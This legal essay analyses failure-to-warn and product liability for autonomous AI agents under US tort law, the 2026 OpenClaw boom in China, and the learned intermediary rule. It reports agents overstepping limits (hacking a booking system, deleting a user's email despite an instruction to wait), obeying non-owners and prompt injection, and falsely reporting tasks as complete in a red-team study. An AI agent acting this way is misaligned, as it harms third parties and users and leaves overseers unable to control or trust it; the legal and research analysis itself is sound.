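# Duty to Warn and Liability for Autonomous AI Agents in American, European and Chinese Law

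## The companies behind an agent and what a duty to warn requires

An autonomous agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions through tools, accounts and files, with little step-by-step approval from a person. People use agents to book appointments, answer mail, write code and buy things. A person harmed by an agent will usually seek compensation under tort law, the branch of civil law that decides when one party must pay for injuring another. Under tort law, a company that knows, or ought to know, that its product is dangerous has a duty to warn the people at risk. If it gives no warning or a poor one, a person whom a proper warning would have protected can bring a failure-to-warn claim.

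American courts worked out these rules in cases about tires, meat grinders, drugs and asbestos. Responsibility for an agent's actions is still unsettled in the United States, according to the law firm FKKS, partly because of the number of companies involved.

### From an instruction to an action

In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that a user in Australia had asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class.

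An instruction like that one goes first to an agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts so that it can act. One example is OpenClaw, which many people in China installed in 2026. The framework's maintainers decide what an agent may do by default and when it must stop and ask. The framework sends the instruction and a list of available tools to a language model. A model developer trains the model and supplies it through an interface or as a download. The model returns text that names the next step, such as opening the gym's booking page. The framework carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is done.

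Many frameworks also accept add-on skills, which are packages of instructions and code that outside authors publish so that an agent can handle a particular site or task. A skill for a booking site might send requests straight to the site's server, without using the buttons that a human visitor sees. The software runs either on the user's own computer or on the servers of a cloud host, which may offer ready-made installation. The deployer is the person or business that set the agent up, chose its model and gave it passwords. A private user is often his own deployer, while a company that sets up an agent for its staff or customers is a deployer with many users.

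The person who lost the place in the class is a stranger to all of them and had no reason to read any warning they gave.

Losing a place in a class is hardly worth a lawsuit, and product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. Suppose instead that a user asks for an early appointment at a fully booked clinic, the agent cancels another patient's appointment to make room, and the delay makes that patient's illness worse. The patient could blame the user, the deployer, the framework's maintainers, the model developer, the skill's author or the cloud host.

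### Three kinds of defect

What she must prove depends on what was wrong with the product. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products dates from 1998. It is a summary of the law that does not bind courts, though many follow it. It recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline fracture that makes one soda bottle explode.
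- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, which a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided.
- A warning defect is the absence of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Courts can be strict about keeping these separate. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, includes a 2007 Texas case in which the owner of a nearly new Ford pickup had won $215,380 after its rear axle assembly came apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a deviation from Ford's own specifications. That requirement would be a problem for the clinic patient, because a model that cancels her appointment has probably not deviated from its specifications, since every copy works the same way.

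The kind of defect also determines how much the company's conduct matters. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took all possible care. Under fault liability, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which the injured person must normally prove. American courts apply full strict liability mainly to manufacturing defects. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to the courts' original reasons for strict liability. A manufacturer can test its output and spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, while a customer can hardly prove what went wrong on an assembly line. Those reasons are weaker when every unit came out as planned. Most courts therefore weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a warning was reasonable, so a "strict liability" claim over a missing warning can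 closely resemble a fault claim.

All this assumes that an agent is a product. Courts have sometimes treated software that supplies information as a service, and a service provider is normally liable only for fault. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, expects American courts to class agents as products, and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software. If an American court instead classed the agent as a service, the patient could still sue for negligence, because software developers have a duty to give users adequate instructions.

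### What a failure-to-warn claim requires

A failure-to-warn claim has four elements: a risk that the company knew or could have known about, a duty owed to this person, an inadequate warning, and proof that a better warning would have changed what happened.

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), covers only risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the defendant made or sold the product. New Jersey is harder on sellers. In a 2020 opinion, the state's supreme court assumed that a manufacturer knows its product's potential to injure, and asked only whether it had warned with reasonable prudence.

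Herbosch argues that it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable, even if the exact accident was not. The model developer in the clinic case need not have imagined a cancelled appointment if it could foresee that agents sometimes override other people's interests in systems they can reach. Sharkey points to a section of the 1998 Restatement under which a seller may have to warn even after the sale, once it knows or should know of a substantial risk. Reports like the one from Australia therefore matter legally, because after August 2026 it is harder for anyone who sells agents to claim that this kind of harm was unknowable.

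The duty must also extend to the person who was hurt. In the nineteenth century, normally only people who had a contract with the seller could sue. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century New York case about a car, ended that limit, so that even a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. The patient can therefore sue even though she never bought an agent. But there may have been no duty to warn her personally. As Herbosch reads the American cases, the warning must go to the person who uses the product and to those who oversee its use, rather than to whoever is later harmed. In medicine, warning the doctor can be enough under the learned intermediary rule. If that rule is applied by analogy to the clinic, the patient's safety depends on what the companies told the deployer and how the deployer responded.

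Courts and scholars disagree about what an injured person must show to prove that a warning was inadequate. Hoffman (2017) describes a suit against Ford in which the Missouri Supreme Court did not require the plaintiffs to say what an adequate warning would have been. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the 1998 Restatement's volume on products, have since argued that plaintiffs should have to propose a reasonable alternative warning, according to a review in Jotwell. Their rule would be hard on a stranger, who may not know which settings or instructions the deployer saw. More warnings do not always help, because people who must constantly override alerts stop paying attention to them. Herbosch adds that too many warnings from developers make this worse. If a framework asks for approval forty times an hour, users will probably approve the requests quickly, with little review.

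### Would anyone have listened?

The last element is often the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if warned. The Missouri court called this a "Catch-22" because the plaintiff has to prove what she would have done, but the judge must exclude her evidence as speculation.

Some states avoid this problem with a heeding presumption. Once the plaintiff shows that an adequate warning was missing, the court presumes that she would have followed one, and the defendant must prove otherwise. A survey on JD Supra counted sixteen states that expressly recognise the presumption, some of them only in limited circumstances. New Jersey adopted it in 1993, and a defendant there can defeat it with evidence that the plaintiff would have disregarded the warning (*Theer v. Philip Carey*, N.J. Supreme Court, 1993). According to the state-by-state list in Bexis (2014), Alabama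 refuses the presumption and demands substantial evidence that the plaintiff would have read and followed the warning and so avoided the accident. Nevada's supreme court also refuses it, and has observed that warnings "often go unread or, where read, ignored" (quoted by the law firm Butler Snow).

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied New York law and reached much the same result as the presumption by different reasoning. Luis Liriano was seventeen and had been in his job for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. The grinder's safety guard had come off while the machine was in his employer's possession, and the machine carried no warning to use one. Hobart, the manufacturer, argued that there was no evidence a warning would have stopped Liriano or persuaded his employer to use the guard. The court replied that if an omission is negligent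 precisely because it tends to cause a certain injury, and that injury follows, the defendant must produce evidence that the omission was not the cause.

The clinic patient would need this reasoning more than Liriano did. She would never have read a warning, so a presumption about her own behaviour would not help her. The court would have to presume that the deployer would have heeded one. *Liriano* gives some support for this, since Hobart's failed objection covered the employer's reaction as well as the worker's. The defendants might still rebut the presumption if the agent's logs show that the deployer had clicked past a dozen earlier alerts.

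Sellers need not warn of obvious dangers. New York courts have found no duty to warn about diving headfirst into an above-ground pool four feet deep. In another grinder case, which the New York Appellate Digest reports, a man lost several fingers when he reached into a running machine for a piece of cheese, and the court held that the danger was open and obvious.

Liriano won although most people know that meat grinders are dangerous. The court explained that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. It gave the example of a mountain road, where drivers can see that the road is steep but may need a sign to learn that there is a detour. Likewise, a worker who knows that a grinder can injure him may not know that it comes with a guard. Similarly, most users probably know by now that AI systems make mistakes, but fewer will know that they can confine an agent to a restricted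 account or make it ask before it cancels or deletes anything. On the court's reasoning, a framework's maintainers could not use the common knowledge that AI makes mistakes to excuse their failure to tell users about those settings.

### When a warning is not enough

A clear warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. The tire's label forbade this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Martinez argued that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim, would have prevented the explosion, and he did not complain about the label. Competitors had adopted such a bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after it made his tire. The court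 upheld the jury's finding that the tire was defective.

Goodrich had relied on a comment in the 1965 Restatement that lets a seller assume people will read and heed its warning. Under the comment, a product that is safe for people who follow the warning is not defective. The court rejected the comment, as the 1998 Restatement had. Warnings remain one factor for the jury, and the injured person must show that the safer design's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, including any added cost or loss of usefulness.

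This rule and the heeding presumption both place the risk of human inattention on the manufacturer, though they look inconsistent. Some courts presume that people would have obeyed a missing warning, yet a manufacturer that does give a warning may not count on people obeying it.

For an agent, the counterpart of the stronger bead might be a framework that will not cancel a booking until a person approves. FKKS expects plaintiffs to argue that agents without human approval for high-stakes actions are defective in design. Documentation telling deployers to supervise their agents would be a weak defence against that claim. The maintainers would do better to argue that requiring approval makes agents less useful, because people buy them to avoid approving every step. But requiring approval only for irreversible actions or those involving other people's data would preserve much more of that convenience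 than requiring it for everything, and a jury could well find the narrower rule reasonable.

### Why agents strain these rules

In the clinic case, suppose that the deployer left the agent logged in with permission to change bookings, that the model tended to keep trying until a task succeeded, and that the skill sent its requests to a server that did not check who was cancelling. A different party chose each of these, and without any one of them the patient would have kept her appointment. The suppliers could have warned, accurately, that the model may take unintended actions, that the framework should run with few permissions, and that the skill needs access to the booking account. But the danger came from the combination, and perhaps only the deployer was in a position to see it.

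Warning the user is harder because an agent may go from instruction to cancellation in seconds, whereas a mechanic can read a tire's label before he inflates the tire. If the booking site displayed a notice against interfering with other people's appointments, only the agent encountered it. According to FKKS, it is also unsettled whether a user has received notice of a website's terms when his agent encounters them. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A court must still divide the loss among the human parties.

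Herbosch thinks existing law can cope with AI agents, and that tort law needs "careful refinement, rather than wholesale replacement." He examines the incentives that liability gives to developers, deployers and victims, and finds that most of the difficulties with agents have precedents. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, for example, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. In his view, warnings help protect the developer and raise the standard of care for the deployer, which has to be more careful the more it has been told. His suggested refinements include treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring strict liability, and making it easier for victims to prove causation.

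Renee Henson went further in 2024, proposing that courts treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make even careful companies strictly liable for harm. A good warning would then do little to protect the company that gave it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful, which would leave plaintiffs to prove negligence.

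Herbosch has the stronger argument for most harms that agents cause today, since a cancelled appointment or a deleted file is a familiar kind of injury. His argument about foreseeability is weaker because it assumes that current systems perform specific, limited tasks, which makes the kinds of harm they cause easy to identify. He accepts that greater autonomy could change this, but a general-purpose agent with access to a person's mail, files and bank account already fits the assumption poorly. The more an agent can do, the harder it is for any of the companies behind it to write a warning that is both specific enough to act on and short enough to read.

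## OpenClaw in China in 2026: who built, hosted, promoted and warned

China's OpenClaw boom of early 2026 involved every kind of company in the clinic example. National agencies warned about the software, while cities and districts offered money to people who used it.

### The software and its makers

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster" after its logo and called setting up an agent "raising a lobster". Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that users choose which model it runs on. The options include models from OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot in China.

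Steinberger later joined OpenAI. According to OpenClaw's website, a non-profit called the OpenClaw Foundation now employs the core developers and signs every release, and donors such as OpenAI and Amazon do not control the project. The software has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it and provides no warranty. There is no paid version, so the people who choose the default settings earn nothing from sales. The companies that profited from the boom, by renting out servers and selling model use, mostly did not write the original framework.

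OpenClaw needs extensive permissions to be useful. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice for staff and students, lists running system commands, reading local files, calling outside services and installing extensions. An agent can also send messages from the accounts its user connects.

The maintainers disclosed the danger in their documentation. They call OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment", state that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advise users to begin with the smallest access that works. They also describe prompt injection as "not solved". In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. The general warnings were already in the documentation of 21 February 2026, before the March boom.

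The default settings are harder to defend. According to the current documentation, an agent with a single trusted user may run commands on the host computer without asking for approval, and the maintainers call this an intentional choice about user experience. Users can choose to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do less damage, and the same page has a stricter configuration they can copy. If these defaults also applied in March, an injured person could argue, as Martinez did about the tire, that the makers knew of a safer design and left it out of the standard product.

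### Alerts and offers, February to April

The warnings and the promotion overlapped, sometimes on the same day:

- 5 February: The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an alert. Its monitoring had found installations whose default or improper settings left them open to attacks and leaks, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).
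- Early March: An account affiliated with the state secrecy administration urged government agencies to exercise extreme caution.
- 6 March: Nearly 1,000 people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed OpenClaw for them.
- 7 March: Shenzhen's Longgang district released draft measures to support OpenClaw, the first in a series that Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) describes.
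- 8 March: Xinhua, the state news agency, published an introduction to OpenClaw together with a risk warning.
- 9 March: The national hi-tech district in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, published its own draft.
- 10 March: The national computer emergency team issued a risk notice. Tencent launched a suite of OpenClaw products on the same day.
- 11 March: MIIT's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. Users should install official updates, limit exposure to the internet, grant as few permissions as possible, take care with skill marketplaces, guard against manipulation and browser hijacking, and maintain long-term defences. That day the National Supercomputing Internet, a computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens, the units of text for which users pay model developers.
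- 13 March: A centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet.
- 22 March: The emergency team and an industry association issued guidelines for users, enterprises, cloud hosts and developers.
- 17 April: The emergency team issued a further advisory, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026) records.

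MIIT issued its first alert a month before the queue at Tencent, so a company that began offering OpenClaw in March could hardly argue under the American test that the dangers were unknowable.

*Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that the emergency team's notice of 10 March described two risks from attackers, hidden instructions in web pages that could leak a user's keys and malicious plugins that steal passwords. The notice also described a risk that involves no attacker, in which an agent misunderstands a command and deletes important email.

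*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the guidelines of 22 March told individuals to use a dedicated device or an isolated environment, to avoid administrator privileges and to keep sensitive personal data out of OpenClaw. But the project advertises an agent that organises the user's inbox and calendar, so keeping sensitive data out would mean giving up much of what OpenClaw is for. A seller should therefore expect many users to ignore that instruction.

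The public security centre reported that default settings allowed access from any outside address without authentication. The university notice attributes such exposure to older versions, and according to the current documentation, the software by default accepts only local connections and requires authentication. The maintainers seem to have fixed the problem in the software, which protects people who never read a notice.

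### One-click installation

Liao and Chen report that Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, all offered one-click installation. Gordon adds that Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com and ByteDance's cloud unit embraced OpenClaw or a variant of it. Moonshot and MiniMax supplied both the model and an easy way to install the agent, which makes it harder for them to present themselves as distant component suppliers.

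One-click installation probably also removed the step where users would have seen the documentation. The crowd at Tencent ranged from children to retirees, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Neither that report nor Gordon's mentions the engineers explaining the settings. Other installers charged 500 yuan (about $72) for a visit, and the university warned that untrustworthy installers could plant malicious software.

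Xiaomi, the phone maker, was more careful. It let only invited users test its own agent and advised enthusiasts to back up their data and work in a controlled environment. Safer versions for businesses soon followed. According to headlines collected by DoNews, a Chinese technology site, Baidu launched one on 22 March with a sandbox and controls over what the agent may do, and Tencent launched another on 2 April with its own security layers. These products suggest that cloud hosts could add protections within weeks, although they don't show that the same protections would have suited a free consumer version.

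### What the local governments offered

The Longgang District government made one of the most detailed offers in *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, a draft of ten measures for OpenClaw and "one-person companies", businesses that a single founder runs with AI tools. The district would encourage platforms to open "lobster service zones" that install OpenClaw for free, and would subsidise those that qualify. A firm that bought or built OpenClaw agents could recover up to 40% of the cost, capped at 2 million yuan (about $290,000) a year. Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan for important code, skills for local industries or applications that connect OpenClaw to robots and similar devices. Buyers of a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent ready to use, would get 30% off the market price.

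Larger sums were available for demonstration projects, up to 4 million yuan for an industry-leading one. The most widely reported figure, 10 million yuan, is the maximum for equity investment in early-stage companies, although some press accounts implied it was a grant.

None of the ten measures makes funding conditional on safe settings or requires the subsidised installers to pass on MIIT's warning, which the ministry had issued a month before the district published the draft.

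Other places made similar offers. Wuxi's 12-measure draft offered up to 5 million yuan in individual support and included compliance provisions (China Daily, *AI assists smart governance in Futian*, 2026). The hi-tech zone in Hefei, an inland city, offered up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers. Longhua, another Shenzhen district, published a draft on 10 March offering up to 20 million yuan for key projects, though it covered AI agents generally (Shenzhen Daily, *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry*, 2026).

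Longgang accepted public comments on its draft until 6 April. The draft sets a term of three years but leaves the starting date blank. *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'*, an English notice from the Longgang District government, put the start in 2026. The district does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the draft is good evidence of what officials wanted to encourage, but it is not evidence that anyone received a subsidy under it.

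Shenzhen officials also promoted and used OpenClaw in other ways. On 8 March Longgang began recruiting 100 people to test a storage device with OpenClaw already installed. A research centre under the city's health commission ran a training session that thousands attended. The neighbouring Futian district became a deployer itself, with an OpenClaw-based agent that checks documents for health permits and gives staff an advisory opinion. Whether a government can be liable for such promotion is a separate question.

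According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, national authorities seemed to tolerate the local experiments while worrying about security, and had no unified policy yet. A unified policy on agents followed in May. Local support later became less tied to OpenClaw. For example, a June draft from Beijing's Dongcheng District government, *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施*, would cover half of a one-person company's computing or model costs, up to 1 million yuan, for work with AI tools in general.

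*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the craze had faded by September, mainly because OpenClaw was difficult to use and expensive to run. It also reports that the United States then had more installations than China. The project still scheduled its main conference for Shenzhen on 4–6 December.

### Deleted mail, stray messages and open doors

The two best-known accidents happened to Americans, and both rest on the user's own account. In February, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to wait for her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident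 1542* (2026) describes only an attempted deletion and includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction when the software condensed a long conversation to save space.

If Yue was right about the cause, a warning to "tell your agent to ask first" would not have helped, because she had done that. She had also tried the agent for weeks on a less important inbox. Software that blocked every deletion until she approved it would not have depended on the model retaining her instruction.

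Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his agent access to his messages. He said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts (Bloomberg, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). Those contacts were in the same position as the clinic patient.

The evidence of individual losses in China is thinner. Liao and Chen cite a developer's social media post about a friend who left a browser open to the internet while using OpenClaw and then had repeated fraudulent charges on a credit card. This second-hand anecdote does not establish that OpenClaw caused the fraud. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' response to a backlash from "lobster victims", but that label does not show how many people lost anything.

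The large figures measure risk rather than actual harm. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a risk analysis, cites a February count by the security company SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 installations exposed on the public internet, and at least 110 disclosed vulnerabilities by the end of that month. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice gives a worldwide figure of over 340,000 exposed installations. The higher number may reflect growth, a different method or both. Security researchers also found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February, many posing as trading or social media tools (ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026)).

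Unexpected bills were a common complaint. *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (Global Voices, 2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who put the cost of the best models at hundreds of yuan a day. According to the university notice, one reason is that OpenClaw regularly contacts the model even when its user is doing nothing, and each contact uses tokens. These are estimates and warnings, not verified cases of ruinous bills.

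### What two weeks of testing revealed

A company can learn what its product can do by testing it, before anyone complains. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. The agents had lasting memory, email, Discord chat and unrestricted ability to run commands. Four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers who impersonated owners or planted instructions.

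The team describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and consumed computing resources without limit. One disabled its own email client to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Such reports undermine the usual advice to supervise an agent, because a deployer who relies on them may see nothing wrong.

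The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to provoke failures, and they gave the agents broad permissions. Some attacks failed, and one agent refused to help forge an email. Still, letting an agent run any command is close to the default that OpenClaw's maintainers describe for a single trusted user.

The experiment's timing and the resources it required matter most for a duty to warn. It was under way on 10 February, almost a month before Tencent's installation event. Cloud hosts and model developers with far larger staffs could have run a similar experiment before they offered the software to retirees. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the harm and ask legal scholars to take up the question.

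The public notices described above were aimed at people who ran or supplied agents. None addressed the people whom someone else's agent might write to, impersonate or cut off.

| Party | What it knew or could have known | Since when | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's maintainers | No setup was perfectly secure | 21 February at the latest | Readers of the documentation |
| MIIT | Default or improper settings exposed users to attack | 5 February at the latest | The public, with practical advice on 11 March |
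| State secrecy administration | The software posed security risks | Early March at the latest | Government agencies |
| National emergency team | Agents could leak keys, delete email and load malicious plugins | 10 March at the latest | The public; cloud hosts and developers too on 22 March |
| Tencent and other cloud hosts | The risks in MIIT's public alert | 5 February | Reports of Tencent's 6 March event mention no warning |
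| Moonshot and MiniMax, as model developers | The same alert, and whatever their own testing would have shown | February | No warning reported |
| Xiaomi | Its own agent was experimental | 6 March at the latest | Prospective testers |
| Longgang district | The risks in MIIT's public alert | 5 February, a month before its draft | Nobody, in the draft itself |
| People who installed an agent | Whatever notices and documentation they had read | Varied | No reports of warnings to the people their agents contacted |

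## The learned intermediary rule in drug cases and its fit to agents

During the OpenClaw boom, almost every supplier could point to someone closer to the user who might have explained the danger. OpenClaw's maintainers could point to the cloud hosts, and a model developer could point to whoever installed the software. This seldom excuses a manufacturer under American law. Its duty extends to everyone the product may foreseeably endanger, and warning the immediate buyer is normally not enough. The best-known exception is the learned intermediary rule, under which a drug maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor need not also warn the patient. The rule covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, so applying it to an agent outside medicine requires an argument by analogy.

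### From a reason for liability to a limit on it

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from a case that the drug company Sterling Drug lost. Maxine Cornish, of Kansas, took its arthritis drug Aralen every day for about four years, until December 1962, and it permanently damaged her sight. A British medical journal had described the condition in October 1959. Sterling added the risk to a product card in 1960, but there was evidence that doctors did not regularly consult such cards. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963. The jury awarded Cornish $110,000, later reduced to $80,000.

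In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1967, usually dated to 1966), Sterling Drug argued on appeal that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people suffer. Some courts had accepted this argument for products sold over the counter, because a label does not help shoppers who do not know they are sensitive. The Eighth Circuit distinguished those cases because a patient has a doctor, whom it called "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knew which symptoms to look for would have had an excellent chance of preventing the injury, so the court treated the doctor's presence as a reason to require a warning.

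Later courts relied on the doctor's role to limit a drug company's duty to warn. Judge Wisdom gave the classic explanation in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (5th Cir. 1974). He reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and that the doctor weighs a drug's dangers against the needs of a particular patient. The company therefore has to warn only the doctor.

The American Law Institute put the rule into section 6(d) of its 1998 Restatement, which *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (O'Hern, 1999) quotes. Under that section, a drug or device is defective if its maker does not give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker knows or has reason to know that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient directly.

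In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court restated three features of medical practice that support the rule. The doctor has the training to understand the warning, while a patient who read the technical information on her own might refuse a treatment she needs. The doctor also knows the patient's condition and recommends the drug for her in particular. Finally, informed consent law requires the doctor to tell her the material risks of the treatment.

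The doctor's duty of disclosure also gives the patient someone to sue. She has a claim against the doctor if the company gave a proper warning and the doctor didn't pass it on, and against the company if it never warned the doctor. Few of the people who stand between an agent's makers and its users owe a comparable duty.

### Where the doctor was missing or passive

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of thirty-nine, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. He became paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Six months earlier the Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine carried a risk of less than one case of polio per million doses, mainly for adults, and an advisory committee had recommended that only children receive it in mass campaigns. Wyeth enclosed extracts from the report with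 every 100-dose bottle, but neither the pharmacist nor Davis read them.

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Judge Merrill held for the Ninth Circuit that Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine, either by giving it directly or by obliging the buyer to give it. No doctor had weighed the risk for each person, and Wyeth knew this because its own salesman had managed the campaign. The vaccine's risk was tiny, but so was Davis's risk of catching polio naturally, so he had a real choice to make. A dissenting judge thought Wyeth had done enough by telling the local medical society about the risk, since the society then decided to go ahead.

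Wyeth had a less active role in *Reyes*. Eight-month-old Anita Reyes developed polio after receiving the vaccine at a Texas county clinic in 1970. The nurse had read the warning in Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Wyeth said that it had no part in running the clinic and did not know how it worked. The court still upheld a $200,000 verdict against Wyeth because it had reason to know how the vaccine would be given. Wyeth's own expert had testified that the industry knew most people received it in mass programmes or county clinics. The federal government used mass programmes again for swine flu in 1976.

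Oral contraceptives raised a different problem, because a doctor did prescribe them. Carole MacDonald was twenty-six when she began taking Ortho's pills in 1973, and three years later a stroke destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not MacDonald herself. She had received a booklet that mentioned fatal blood clots and brain damage but did not use the word "stroke".

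Massachusetts' highest court reinstated her verdict in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), in an opinion by Justice Abrams. The court reasoned that a healthy woman usually chooses the pill herself and sees the doctor about it only once a year, and that Ortho could easily reach her in writing. The ruling rests on a general principle of Massachusetts law that a manufacturer may rely on a middleman only when its reliance is reasonable. The dissenting judge replied that a doctor must still exercise professional judgment before prescribing the pill, and that nearly every other court had kept the ordinary rule. At least one manufacturer has since met the duty to warn users directly. Hoffman (2016) describes a later Massachusetts case, *Niedner*, in which an appeals court found a contraceptive's warnings to its user plain and comprehensive.

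In *Perez*, Wyeth allegedly promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. The New Jersey Supreme Court examined four reasons that a legal scholar had given for the rule: it protects the doctor-patient relationship, doctors are better placed to inform patients, manufacturers cannot reach patients, and the information is complex. The court thought that only the last might still apply when a company advertises directly to patients. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly claim to be unable to reach patients. If Wyeth had informed and advertised to doctors only, the users could not have claimed that it should have warned them directly.

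Few courts followed New Jersey. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), *Perez* was still the only decision to set the rule aside for drugs marketed directly to consumers. The Fifth Circuit had applied the rule to the same contraceptive under Texas law.

West Virginia went furthest in rejecting the rule but later reversed course. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), a patient's estate had sued her doctor and the maker of the drug Propulsid. The maker argued that the doctor should not have prescribed the drug given her medical conditions and other medicines (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023). The state's highest court refused to adopt the rule. Insure Reinsure reports that the court considered the rule outdated, partly because drug companies now market to the public.

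The West Virginia Legislature adopted the rule nine years later in *SB 15* (2016). WLF's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counted West Virginia as the thirty-eighth state to recognise it. Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy* reads the statute as the Restatement's rule without its exceptions. That reading may be too strong, because the statute declares an intention to "adopt and allow the development of" the doctrine, which gives judges some room to develop it. The statute covers only prescription drugs and medical devices, so it would not protect the maker of an ordinary agent.

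### Causation after *Himes v. Somatics*

A patient whose doctor was not properly warned must still prove that a better warning would have made a difference. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy 26 times after at least nine drugs had failed to relieve her depression. She alleged that it caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of those risks. The doctor's testimony indicated that he would have recommended the treatment even with a warning about them. A federal trial court therefore ruled against her, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court what she had to prove.

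The court held unanimously in June 2024 that a patient does not have to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation. She can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the warning and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still advised it. The court reasoned that informed consent would be pointless if only the doctor's decision counted. It chose an objective test because an injured patient will naturally believe that she would have refused.

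This is still difficult to prove. A jury must consider how ill the patient was, what alternatives remained and how strongly the doctor favoured the treatment. The court acknowledged that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last resort that the doctor thought necessary to save her life. It did not decide whether Himes should win, or what happens if a doctor never reads the manufacturer's warnings, as Somatics said happened here. Decisions in Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio suggest that only the doctor's prescribing decision matters, although Groban notes that none expressly considered Himes's argument. Boranian, who writes for lawyers defending drug companies, complains that plaintiffs are already stretching the ruling.

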